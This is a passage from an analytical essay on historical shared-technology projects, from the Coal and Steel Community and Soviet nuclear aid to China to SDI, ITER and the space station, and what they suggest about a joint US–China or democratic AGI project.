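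Euratom achieved less, partly because France wanted an independent nuclear programme and West German industry preferred to deal directly with American suppliers. Uranium also proved plentiful and oil stayed cheap, so nobody badly needed a common supplier. Euratom still inspects civilian nuclear sites, but it never ran Europe's nuclear industry. Governments were more willing to share control of coal and steel, two old industries, than of a new technology in which one of them hoped to get ahead, which is discouraging for AI.

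### Do trade and shared organisations prevent conflict?

One case cannot show whether arrangements like the Community generally reduce conflict, so political scientists have compared thousands of pairs of countries. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal studied militarised disputes from 1886 to 1992, concentrating on neighbours and on pairs that included a great power. In a militarised dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Pairs that belonged to many of the same international organisations had a 24 per cent lower risk of a dispute each year than otherwise similar pairs that shared a typical number. The reduction was 43 per cent for high trade, 33 per cent for democracy and 71 per cent for all three together.

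A 24 per cent reduction is useful but not dramatic. For two countries with a 3 per cent chance of a dispute each year, it would lower the chance of at least one dispute in ten years from about 26 to 21 per cent. Most such disputes stop far short of war.

Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon objected in *Dirty Pool* (2001) that pairs of countries differ in lasting ways that these studies do not measure. They compared each pair only with itself in other years between 1951 and 1992, and the apparent benefits of trade and democracy disappeared. Oneal and Russett replied that this method discards every pair that never had a dispute, which is most of them, and that the benefits reappear when the data start in the 1880s.

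Another problem is that peace may cause trade. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated both effects together in *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004) and found that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that the result changes once the model properly accounts for countries' size and the distance between them. The dispute is partly about statistical choices on which reasonable people differ, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one percentage.

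The evidence that shared organisations reduce the risk of war is weaker than the evidence that trade does. A count of memberships gives a postal union the same weight as the Coal and Steel Community, and states that expect to get along are more likely to join the same organisations. The type of organisation also seems to matter. Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom found in 2004 that the organisations most likely to help keep the peace had strong institutions and a security mandate, and that quarrels among members made them less effective. In 2006 Jon Pevehouse and Russett found that organisations made up mostly of democracies reduced deadly disputes, but found no clear benefit from others. A joint US–China AI project could have strong institutions and a security mandate, but its members would be rivals and only one would be a democracy.

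### The missing guarantor

The United States backed the Coal and Steel Community without joining it. Monnet wanted to break up the Ruhr's big coal and steel combines, but he needed John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, to get it done. For that reason, *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (1996) treats the Community as a bargain more between West Germany and America than between West Germany and France. It adds that the safeguards proved unnecessary and unenforceable, which may partly explain the Community's success.

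A guarantor matters most if a partner defects. In the model of preventive war, the declining state B accepted a sharing arrangement only if it thought a breakout fairly unlikely. If a powerful outsider could hold A's chance of victory down to 0.7 even after a breakout, B would prefer peace even if it were certain that A would cheat, because war becomes the better choice for B only when that chance reaches 0.75. France could take a risk on Germany because American troops limited what Germany could do with its steel.

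No country could act as guarantor for the United States and China. Their nuclear weapons would make war very destructive, which restrains them somewhat as a guarantor would, but neither could use those weapons to force the other to reopen a laboratory to inspectors. Washington and Moscow cooperated on fusion and in space without a guarantor, but neither gave up control of an industry that supplied its weapons.

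China is also not a defeated country under occupation. American limits on chip exports roughly resemble the old limits on German steel, and Washington could offer to lift them in return for common controls, much as France did. The offer would be worth less to China, though, because it can get around the limits by making its own chips, whereas West Germany could not end the occupation by itself.

A joint AI project would also need much faster procedures. Under the 1951 treaty, a government accused of a violation had two months to appeal. That was reasonable when a steelworks took years to build, but it would be far too slow in an intelligence explosion.

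If both governments came to believe that uncontrolled AI was dangerous, it might become a common threat, as the Soviet Union was for France and West Germany. But Soviet armies threatened those two countries from outside, so each had some reason to want the other strong. Uncontrolled AI would come from the partners' own laboratories, and each advance by one would increase the danger to both.

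## Soviet help for China's atomic bomb

Soviet help for China's atomic bomb is the clearest case of a great power sharing a decisive technology with a partner that became an enemy. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised to give China a sample bomb and to help it build the industry to make its own. Like France and West Germany, the two countries were allies with a common enemy, in their case the United States. But the Soviet Union recalled its nuclear experts within three years. Less than twelve years after the promise, Soviet and Chinese soldiers were killing each other on the border, and the Soviet government was hinting that it might destroy China's nuclear sites.

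### What Moscow shared

Stalin offered to protect China with Soviet nuclear weapons but would not share the secret of making them. After Stalin died in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev wanted Mao Zedong's support in the struggle for the Soviet leadership. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to describe their dealings over the bomb. When Mao asked for help with nuclear weapons in October 1954, Khrushchev was surprised and advised him to spend the money on the economy. He offered a small research reactor as a compromise.

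Mao intended from the start to use the Soviet Union's civilian nuclear help to build a bomb. The United States had threatened China with nuclear attack during a crisis over Taiwan that began in 1954. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Mao told colleagues in 1956 that China had to have the bomb if it didn't want to be bullied. China and the Soviet Union eventually signed six nuclear agreements.

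| Date | Main contents |
|---|---|
| January 1955 | A joint search for uranium in China, with any surplus going to the Soviet Union for payment |
| April 1955 | A research reactor, a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) and training |
| 1956 | Revised uranium terms that let China run its own mines |
| August 1956 | Help with building nuclear plants and laboratories |
| October 1957 | A sample bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and missiles |
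| September 1958 | Details of each project, with completion due in 1959 or 1960 |

The nearest thing to a joint laboratory was an international research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, which eleven communist countries founded in 1956. The Soviet Union paid half the costs and China a fifth, and every member was to receive the results. Wang Ganchang, a Chinese physicist who became the institute's vice director, recalled that his Soviet colleagues explained whatever the Chinese did not know. He later worked on China's first bomb.

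The weapons programme belonged to China alone, and the 1957 accord, as Shen and Xia describe it, gave Moscow no say over how China would use its bombs. Khrushchev agreed to the accord mainly for political reasons. In June 1957 he defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him and immediately sent an envoy to ask for Mao's backing. Mao gave it, and in July Soviet officials, who had put off Chinese requests for months, agreed to help.

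The Soviet-supplied reactor and cyclotron were ready in 1958. Sixty railway cars brought missiles and related equipment, along with 103 specialists to teach Chinese soldiers how to use them. According to Russian sources, 640 Soviet specialists worked on the nuclear programme, while a former Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000.

The help also had limits. Soviet bomb designers could describe only a design from 1951, and each could lecture only on his own part of it. The commander of Soviet missile forces told one general not to answer any Chinese questions. Some advisers had no instructions about what was secret, so they cautiously repeated what the Chinese could already read in newspapers. Nie Rongzhen, a leader of China's weapons programme, concluded that Moscow wanted to stay well ahead and was passing on outdated equipment.

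### Why Moscow stopped

The alliance was already under strain. Khrushchev had denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956, which threatened Mao's own authority, and Mao came to think himself better qualified to lead world communism. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how two Soviet proposals for joint projects made matters worse in 1958. China had asked for help building its own submarine fleet, but Moscow suggested a jointly owned one, as well as a jointly built radio station on Chinese soil. Mao saw both proposals as attempts to control China. The stronger partner had no control over the help it gave without joint ownership, which the weaker partner saw as domination.

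Khrushchev discovered the second problem that summer, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government in Taiwan, without consulting him. Moscow publicly promised to protect China with nuclear weapons, so it shared the risk of a war it had not chosen. Khrushchev complained to Mao that he didn't know what his ally would do the next day. Shen and Xia think the shelling convinced him that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons.

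A quarrel over a captured missile added to the mistrust. During the crisis, an American-made Sidewinder missile fired by Taiwan's air force landed in China without exploding. Moscow asked for it, but the Chinese wanted to study it first. When they handed it over months later, its guidance sensor was missing. Soviet officials suspected that China had kept the sensor, though it might have been lost.

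The Soviet Union was also negotiating a ban on nuclear tests with the United States and Britain. In June 1959, Soviet leaders gave these talks as their reason for withholding the sample bomb (*Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959, Wilson Center Digital Archive). They wrote that the talks could collapse if Western governments learned of the gift. They added that China would need at least two years to produce material for a bomb anyway, and that Soviet weapons would protect China in the meantime.

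The talks were a real concern, but they probably explain the timing of the refusal better than the decision to refuse. Soviet officials had been stalling since 1958. They asked China to build a special storeroom for the sample bomb, then complained that the storeroom was not secure enough. By one account, the bomb sat in a guarded railway car for about six months pending an order to send it.

Moscow at first meant the refusal as a warning, and in September 1959 it was still assigning military specialists to China. But relations did not improve, and in the summer of 1960 Moscow recalled its experts without notice. The last nuclear industry experts had left by 23 August, taking important blueprints with them, although some quietly gave documents to Chinese colleagues. China named its bomb project 596, after the date of the refusal, June 1959.

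### How much time the help saved

The Atomic Archive's *Chinese Becomes A Nuclear Nation* puts the explosive force of the bomb China tested in October 1964 at 25 kilotons, somewhat more than that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Soviet leaders and scientists repeatedly claimed that their help had saved China at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects this and argues that foreign help hindered the program in the longer run. When the Soviet experts left, China had completed only nine of the 30 industrial projects Moscow had promised to support, and it had to shut down nine for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. The Chinese scholars Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, whom Shen and Xia cite, found that Moscow shared advanced technology for the research reactor but not for enriching uranium.

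Soviet help does not seem to have hindered the first bomb, though. The bomb's uranium came from the plant at Lanzhou, where Soviet specialists were still installing equipment in July 1960. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. They also think the Soviet withdrawal may have delayed the test, but they do not estimate either effect in years.

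Soviet help probably saved China several years, and its withdrawal delayed the bomb by less than that. If the Soviet claim were right, China working alone would not have had a bomb before 1979. That seems too late for such a determined government, even a poor one with few nuclear physicists. In 1959 China's leaders expected to need eight more years, but they took a little over five.

### The 1969 crisis

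On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. Gerson puts the Soviet dead at 31, while *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001), a collection of American documents, puts them at about 50. Mao apparently meant to discourage a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union had roughly doubled its divisions near the border since 1965, and in 1968 it had invaded Czechoslovakia, another communist country. But Soviet leaders took the ambush as proof of Chinese aggression. The two sides fought a larger battle on the island on 15 March, and in August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang.

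Moscow used veiled nuclear threats to press Beijing for talks about the border. In March Soviet radio reminded Chinese listeners how far Soviet missiles could reach, but Beijing took little notice. That summer Soviet officials began asking foreign governments and communist parties how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked an American official the same question over lunch in Washington. The State Department thought the chance of an attack was well below 50 per cent. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, noted that the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly.

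China took the threat seriously after 27 August, when the director of the CIA told reporters about the Soviet enquiries. People in the major cities dug air-raid shelters. In September Beijing agreed to talks, but its leaders then feared that Moscow would use the talks as cover for a surprise attack. Mao left the capital in October, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. The talks began that month and ended the crisis, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) notes that a settlement took more than a decade.

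The common claim that the Soviet Union nearly attacked China rests on fairly thin evidence. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet defector, said the defence minister had wanted to use very large nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good. Gerson thinks Soviet planners probably considered a nuclear strike among other options, but he finds no evidence that the leadership seriously contemplated one. He thinks the threats were meant to force Beijing to negotiate.

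China's bombs seem to have given it little protection. It had fewer than ten medium-range missiles, and most Soviet military specialists thought the missiles would not survive a first strike. Soviet leaders were more afraid of a long war against China's enormous army. In the model of preventive war, peace held because of the damage the Soviet Union would have suffered by fighting, and most of that damage would have come from China's soldiers rather than from the technology Moscow had shared.

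### What the nuclear programme had to do with it

The shared programme did not cause the border fighting. The dispute over the river islands went back to an 1860 treaty that China regarded as forced on it by Russia, and Gerson finds that nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on China's decision to attack at Zhenbao. Soviet help may have held the alliance together for a while, since Khrushchev gave it in return for Mao's support, but within a year of the 1957 accord the two governments were quarrelling over submarines and Taiwan.

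Moscow's broken promise made its split with Beijing more bitter. Beijing took the refusal, and the test-ban treaty that Moscow signed in 1963, as signs that the Soviet Union was working with China's enemies to hold it back. In August 1963 it publicly accused Moscow of tearing up the agreement. The shared programme did not prevent the split, which would probably have happened anyway because the two countries disagreed about ideology, the United States and who should lead the communist movement.

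Without Soviet help, China might also have had few nuclear sites for Moscow to threaten in 1969. Soviet specialists had helped choose the sites, so Moscow must have known their locations far better than Washington did. Even so, Khrushchev chose to accept a Chinese bomb when he turned down the American approach in 1963.

### Britain and the United States

Another nuclear partnership broke up in the 1940s without any danger of war. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill merged the British atomic project into the much larger American one. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving third parties information about it. British scientists went to work at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration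 after the war.

Two years later, Congress passed the McMahon Act of August 1946, which made it a crime to give secret atomic information to any foreign country, including Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret.

British leaders were angry and reacted much as Mao later did. In October 1946 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, insisted that Britain must have its own bomb whatever it cost, because he did not want any successor to be spoken to the way the American secretary of state had just spoken to him. In January 1947 the government decided to build a bomb, and it tested one in October 1952. The knowledge British scientists had gained at Los Alamos helped them greatly.

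In both cases, the stronger partner broke a promise and the weaker one built a bomb partly with what it had learned. But no British or American government seriously feared an attack by the other country. Britain relied on the United States for money and for protection against the Soviet Union, and the two countries had no territorial dispute. In 1958 Congress changed the law and their nuclear cooperation resumed, just as the Soviet Union was beginning to withhold help from China. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that the political relationship affected the risk of war more than the sharing did.

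### When a shared project breaks up

The Soviet case suggests that ending a shared project can look hostile, and that it leaves the former partner stronger than if the project had never existed. Both points need testing against other shared projects. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called Moscow's refusal to supply the sample bomb a "blunder" because it came too late to stop China's programme and left Moscow without leverage.

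Stopping help to a partner late can increase the danger it poses. Suppose this danger is the partner's future strength multiplied by the chance that it becomes an enemy, which is now 30 per cent. If stopping help would leave the partner 40 per cent weaker than it would otherwise have been, stopping reduces the danger as long as the chance of enmity stays below 50 per cent. If the partner has already learned most of what it needs, stopping might weaken it by only 10 per cent, and the danger would then grow if the chance of enmity rose above about 33 per cent.

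This problem would be worse in a joint AI project between the United States and China. Soviet experts could take blueprints home and leave factories unfinished, but a country that left an AI project could not take back model weights its partner had already copied. The partners would also start as rivals, so each would be quicker to see the other's withdrawal as preparation for a race.

The balance of power in a joint AI project would also be different. In 1960 China had no means of attacking the Soviet Union's nuclear industry, and Moscow was so far ahead that it could safely wait. If two partners of similar strength split up during an intelligence explosion, each might expect the other to gain a decisive advantage within months. Each would also know a lot about where the other's data centres were and how they worked. The weeks after the split could be more dangerous than if the two countries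 had never worked together.

Shared control of the computers might reduce that danger if neither side could keep running the joint systems alone after a split. The partners could also agree to give notice before leaving and to continue inspections during the notice period. China had no such warning in 1960. But a notice period would help only if neither side could use it to copy the weights or prepare a secret programme.

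## American and Soviet sharing of missile defence, fusion and space technology

Moscow gave China nuclear help while the two countries were allies. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but from the 1970s on, they worked together on a space mission and the design of a fusion reactor, and held talks about sharing a defence against nuclear missiles. The scientific projects mostly went ahead, but the shared missile defence was only discussed. Missile defence is the closer parallel to superintelligence, because it seemed to threaten a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

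### Why Moscow feared Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to find ways of shooting down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Most people called it Star Wars. Reagan described it as protection, but Soviet leaders immediately accused him of trying to stop them from retaliating after an American first strike. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* traces their reaction through the papers of a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry.

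Even a mediocre missile shield can look like a weapon, because it is worth much more to the side that strikes first. In 1986 the Soviet Union had about 9,000 warheads on ballistic missiles. Suppose an American shield could stop 500 of them. If the Soviets attacked with everything, about 8,500 would get through. But if the United States struck first and left the Soviets with 600, the same shield would let through only 100. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences in a 1983 estimate that Podvig quotes.

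The Soviet government responded by approving two large research programmes in July 1985, one for ground-based defences and the other for space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. It wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case it decided to deploy a full system. Many of the projects were older, and Podvig thinks the defence industry used SDI to promote them. Meanwhile, a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The government soon concentrated on better missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could defeat a shield, rather than trying to match it.

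In the model of preventive war, the Soviet Union had little reason to attack. If the fast shift in power happens only when the shield works, and war costs each side only 10, war becomes the better choice for Moscow only if it thinks the shield is more than 56 per cent likely to work. A nuclear war would have cost far more than 10. SDI is therefore only a partial test of what governments do when they fear that a rival will disarm them. Soviet leaders also had years to prepare and experts who doubted the technology, and governments might have neither in an intelligence explosion.

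### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

Reagan seems to have been sincere about sharing SDI. In December 1985 his science adviser, George Keyworth, suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly control a defence in space. The national security adviser, John Poindexter, told Reagan in a 1986 memo, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that several government agencies had studied the idea and found it unsuitable. Depending on the arrangement, the Soviets could secretly disable the system or learn how to get past it. The agencies also drew up criteria for any other scheme, which had to show convincingly that the United States did not want superiority, fit American rules on technology transfer, and be invulnerable to countermeasures. It is hard to think of a form of sharing that would have met all three.

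Reagan made the offer in person to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik on 11 October 1986. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he proposed a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He also recalled that America had offered to put nuclear weapons under international control when nobody else had them.

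Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. He said that the United States would not let the Soviets have oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, and that sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think the President knew what the project contained.

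The next morning Reagan argued that sharing was in America's own interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten nobody, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session. The case for sharing AI rests on much the same reasoning. But the planned timing undermined Reagan's argument. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger (1986) had written in *Memorandum for the Record* that the United States would make the defence available once it knew the defence worked. Until then, Moscow would have had to trust a rival that was testing a shield by itself. Reagan also faced the commitment problem, because he was due to leave office in January 1989, long before anyone expected a working system, and could not bind his successors.

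The summit ended over limits on SDI testing, not over the sharing offer. In the final session Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev wanted SDI tests confined to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that afternoon records Gorbachev's objection that wider tests could lead to a system able to destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear potential. The day before, he had said that SDI was of no military concern at present. The two statements are compatible if he feared what ten more years of testing might produce, though he also had a bargaining reason to stress the danger. Weinberger later complained that the United States had offered ten years without deployment, "plus sharing", and "were scorned", according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a National Security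 Planning Group Meeting*.

Reagan did not drop the idea. In February 1987, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, by his new adviser Frank Carlucci, described a defence that an international body would control. The system would fire at every ballistic missile, whoever launched it, and the body could run test launches to check that nobody had rigged the system. But the Soviets would probably need to see the computer programs before they trusted it, and the programs would help them design missiles to evade it. Officials planned to compare the scheme with the Baruch Plan of 1946.

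Carlucci's problem could easily recur with AI. A partner who inspects a military AI system closely enough to trust it may also learn how to fool or sabotage it. Inspecting a uranium mine carries much less of this risk, because knowing how the mine works does not help anyone defeat a bomb.

### A joint shield for friendlier times

Moscow changed its position within a few years. After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, it was unclear for several days who controlled the Soviet nuclear forces, and Washington worried about an accidental or unauthorised launch. In October Gorbachev said he would discuss limited missile defences and suggested joint warning systems. An undated Soviet record in the University of Maryland Digital Archive describes the Americans rejecting such systems.

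In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, offered to develop and run a global missile defence with the United States. That June he and President George H. W. Bush set up a senior group to work on the concept. The George Bush Presidential Library's *Joint United States-Russian Statement* (1992) lists the group's tasks as exploring a shared warning centre, joint work on defence technology, and any treaty changes these would need.

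The plan faded even though relations were better than they had been for decades. In September the United States proposed lifting most of the limits in the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but it did not propose any cooperation. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, explains that Russian weapons makers hoped for American contracts, while Washington was never really interested in their technology. The United States could also build what it wanted alone. Neither government was ready for the enormous bureaucratic effort, and the Clinton administration, which took office in 1993, had little enthusiasm for Star Wars.

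### The warning centre that never opened

A shared warning centre should have been much easier to set up. Russia had inherited an incomplete network of satellites and radars, so it was more likely than the United States to mistake something harmless for an attack. Because such a mistake could kill millions of Americans, it was in the United States' own interest to help Russia improve its warning system. In 1998 the two presidents agreed to exchange information about missile launches.

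According to John Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, talks stopped in the spring of 1999, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. They resumed because both governments worried that computers would fail at the start of 2000. For almost four weeks around the new year, 18 Russian officers watched for missile launches beside American colleagues at an air force base in Colorado, and the two groups seem to have got on well.

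In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin signed an agreement to set up a permanent missile-warning centre in Moscow. It was to cost $7 million and occupy a renovated schoolhouse, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000). The agreement, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), gave the centre's American and Russian heads equal authority and split the costs equally. Each side would report the time, place and direction of a launch and where the missile would probably land.

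Neither side would share raw data from its sensors or even say which sensor had detected the launch. The reports would distinguish one missile from several, but as Steinbruner points out, commanders would most need to know the exact size of an attack and its targets. He thought such a limited exchange might even make the two sides more suspicious in a crisis.

The U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) was never built, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames on liability. The agreement barred construction until the two governments had settled who would pay for any damage, and they also disagreed over Russian taxes on American equipment. By June 2001 the building meant for the centre stood empty, and local teenagers were reportedly drinking there. Lawyers were still arguing over liability seven years later, according to the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008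 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). When the Russians asked what damage the Americans had in mind, the examples included a drunken visitor wrecking computers and an accident in the car park. The main remaining dispute was whether American contractors should get the same protection from claims as government staff.

Liability was a real obstacle to the joint warning centre, but the two governments had solved the same problem for the International Space Station. The 1998 station agreement, which Russia signed, contained a waiver of claims that extended to contractors. A government that badly wanted the warning centre could have pressed for a similar waiver. But the Bush administration cared more about building missile defences, and neither country's military was eager to let outsiders study its warning system.

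### A fusion reactor that nobody needed for war

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. A reactor that holds very hot gas in a magnetic field is of little use for designing hydrogen bombs, though its neutrons could in principle help make bomb material. Governments declassified most research on such reactors in 1958. In 1969, when Western scientists doubted a surprisingly good Soviet result, a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the temperature of the gas and confirmed the result.

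In 1978 the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European atomic agency Euratom began studying an international reactor. Hundreds of scientists met in Vienna several times a year, but Energy Encyclopedia's *ITER organisation* says they made little progress because no government badly wanted such an expensive machine.

The idea of a joint fusion reactor gained political support at the first meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985. Velikhov, whose commission had doubted SDI, had already taken the idea to Gorbachev, according to the interview in ITER's *Evgeny Velikhov*. The last item in the summit's joint statement called for cooperation on fusion, and ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* describes it as one of the few items that governments fully carried out. At Reykjavik the following year, on the same morning that he and Gorbachev could not agree on missile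 defence, Reagan praised their officials' "breakthrough on nuclear fusion". The four partners agreed to design the reactor, called ITER, and began work in 1988.

The United States left the ITER fusion project in 1999 because of the cost and returned in 2003, the year China joined. South Korea and India followed. The reactor is now under construction in southern France. Each partner makes parts of the machine as well as contributing money, so a withdrawal could leave a gap that is hard to fill. Under the 2006 treaty, a member that leaves must still pay its share of the construction costs, but this penalty does not apply to anything a member does outside the project.

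### From Apollo–Soyuz to the space station

At the 1972 Moscow summit, the superpowers signed the treaty limiting missile defences and agreed to connect two spacecraft in orbit. An American Apollo capsule and a Soviet Soyuz docked in July 1975, and their crews visited each other for two days. Engineers had to deal with differences in air pressure and language, and they designed a docking mechanism with matching halves so that neither side had to play the passive part. Each country built and launched its own rocket, and they shared little beyond what they needed to connect the two craft.

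The Apollo-Soyuz mission did not improve relations for long. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and Reagan let the space agreement lapse in 1982 after Poland's communist government imposed martial law. In 1984 he announced an American space station and invited allies, but not the Soviet Union, to join.

By 1993 the American space station was badly over budget, and the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. The Clinton administration invited Russia to join the project. Russia had long experience of running space stations but little money, and Washington wanted to give Russian rocket engineers work so that they would not sell their skills to countries such as Iran. The first part of the International Space Station, which Russia built and the United States paid for, was launched in 1998. Astronauts have lived on the station continuously since November 2000.

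| What the station needs | Who mainly provides it | How far others could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Engines to raise its orbit and avoid debris | Russia | American cargo craft have raised the orbit since 2022, but Russia still does most of this work |
| Electricity | The United States, which also supplies the Russian side | Russia has some solar panels of its own |
| Steering without fuel | American gyroscopes | Russian thrusters must help when the gyroscopes reach their limit |
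| Transport for crews | Russia alone from 2011 to 2020, then both | Each can carry the other's astronauts |

The thin air at the station's altitude slowly drags it towards Earth, so it needs regular pushes from an engine. If Russia left suddenly, its partners would have to find another way to push the station before it sank too low, and the Russian side would lose most of its electricity. The dependence became especially one-sided in 2011, when NASA retired the space shuttle and had to buy every seat to the station from Russia. American companies began carrying astronauts there in 2020.

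### After the attacks on Ukraine

Mutual dependence on the International Space Station did not stop Russia from annexing Crimea in March 2014. NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station, since it had no other way to get its astronauts there. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of the Russian space industry, suggested that the Americans use a trampoline to reach the station, but Russia kept selling them seats. It also kept supplying the rocket engines that the United States used to launch military satellites, an exception to the rule that rivals share only harmless technology.

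The partnership did not make Russia especially careful, even in space. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, which included two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft.

Three months later Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine. Rogozin, by then head of the space agency, hinted that without Russian help the station might fall on the United States or Europe, but Russian engines kept it in orbit. In July 2022 the agencies agreed to exchange seats so that each country would always have someone aboard who could run its equipment. Russia said it would leave after 2024, but later committed to staying until 2028. In February 2026 a Russian cosmonaut again flew to the station in an American capsule.

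ITER also survived the break in relations between Europe and Russia. Russia finished a giant magnet for the reactor and shipped it to France in late 2022. Russian and European researchers were still working on the project together in September 2026, according to Andersen's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (2026). Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) described Russia's role in the project as an exception.

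The partners ended other projects that were easier to abandon. The European Space Agency pulled out of a Mars mission with Russia in 2022, before the joint rover had left Earth. This suggests that dependence holds a shared project together. It is much weaker evidence that dependence keeps the peace, because governments exempted the station and ITER from punishment. Russia kept its place in both projects after invading Ukraine, so the penalty for aggression (k in the model of preventive war) was close to zero.

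Threatening to expel Russia from the International Space Station would probably not have stopped it from attacking Ukraine. NASA paid Russia roughly $4 billion for seats on Soyuz flights between 2006 and 2020, or less than $300 million a year on average. That was a lot of money for the Russian space industry, but tiny compared with what Moscow was willing to spend on controlling Ukraine. Ukraine was also not a partner in the station, which Russia shared with the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada. The United States and Russia have not fought each other directly, but their nuclear weapons explain that far better than the station does.

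### China's separate station

China never joined the International Space Station. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a new law permits it or officials certify that the work would not transfer sensitive technology. The rule is called the Wolf Amendment after its author, Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who was worried about spying and objected to China's human rights record.

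The amendment leaves some room for cooperation. In 2019 NASA notified Congress and then exchanged data with China about a Chinese landing on the far side of the Moon. The amendment also does not forbid projects with many members, and both China and the United States, through its Department of Energy, belong to ITER. But a joint AI laboratory would need much broader permission from Congress.

China finished its own three-part space station, Tiangong, in 2022 and has kept a crew on it since. The government had already approved a plan for a station in 1992, so the Wolf Amendment did not start the programme, though it certainly removed an alternative and may have strengthened Beijing's resolve. Having separate stations has not led to war, and sharing one did not stop Washington and Moscow from becoming enemies again.

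### Cooperation mostly followed politics

The timing suggests that better relations usually caused the cooperation, rather than the other way round. Apollo–Soyuz came out of the thaw of the early 1970s, and Russia joined the space station after the Soviet Union collapsed. Scientists had wanted a joint fusion reactor for years before two leaders looking for something to agree on backed it. When relations worsened, Washington let the space agreement lapse, and Moscow broke off talks on a warning centre just when tension over Yugoslavia made a false alarm more dangerous.

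Cooperation had some effects of its own. Engineers later adapted the Apollo–Soyuz docking mechanism for shuttle flights to the Russian station Mir. Velikhov and other Soviet scientists worked closely with Americans on public studies of SDI, and such contacts can correct exaggerated fears of a rival's technology. But Podvig finds that sceptical experts did not stop the Soviet defence industry from getting programmes to match SDI. The attempt to keep Russian engineers out of the arms trade also had mixed results. In 2000 Congress restricted payments to Russia for the station because of concern about Russian help for Iran's weapons programmes, then relaxed the rule in 2005 because NASA needed Soyuz seats.

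The United States and the Soviet Union never shared a project of great military value, so these cases cannot show what effect one would have had. They chose work that was expensive, useful to both and fairly safe to reveal. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which the two countries helped to found in 1972, also fits this description. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* recommends it as a model for a joint institute on AI safety, and says that spying never became a major problem there because it did no secret research. The comparison is reasonable, since much research on AI safety is already public.

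The most capable AI systems are more like SDI. Each government would worry that sharing them would help the other side's military, and that refusing would look like a bid for superiority. A joint safety institute could work well for decades, as the space station has, without either government knowing what the other was training in secret.

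## A coalition of democracies building AGI together

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that the United States and eight other democracies build AGI together. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members would share the most powerful technology they could build, but only among friendly countries, whereas Washington and Moscow mostly shared technology that was fairly safe to reveal.

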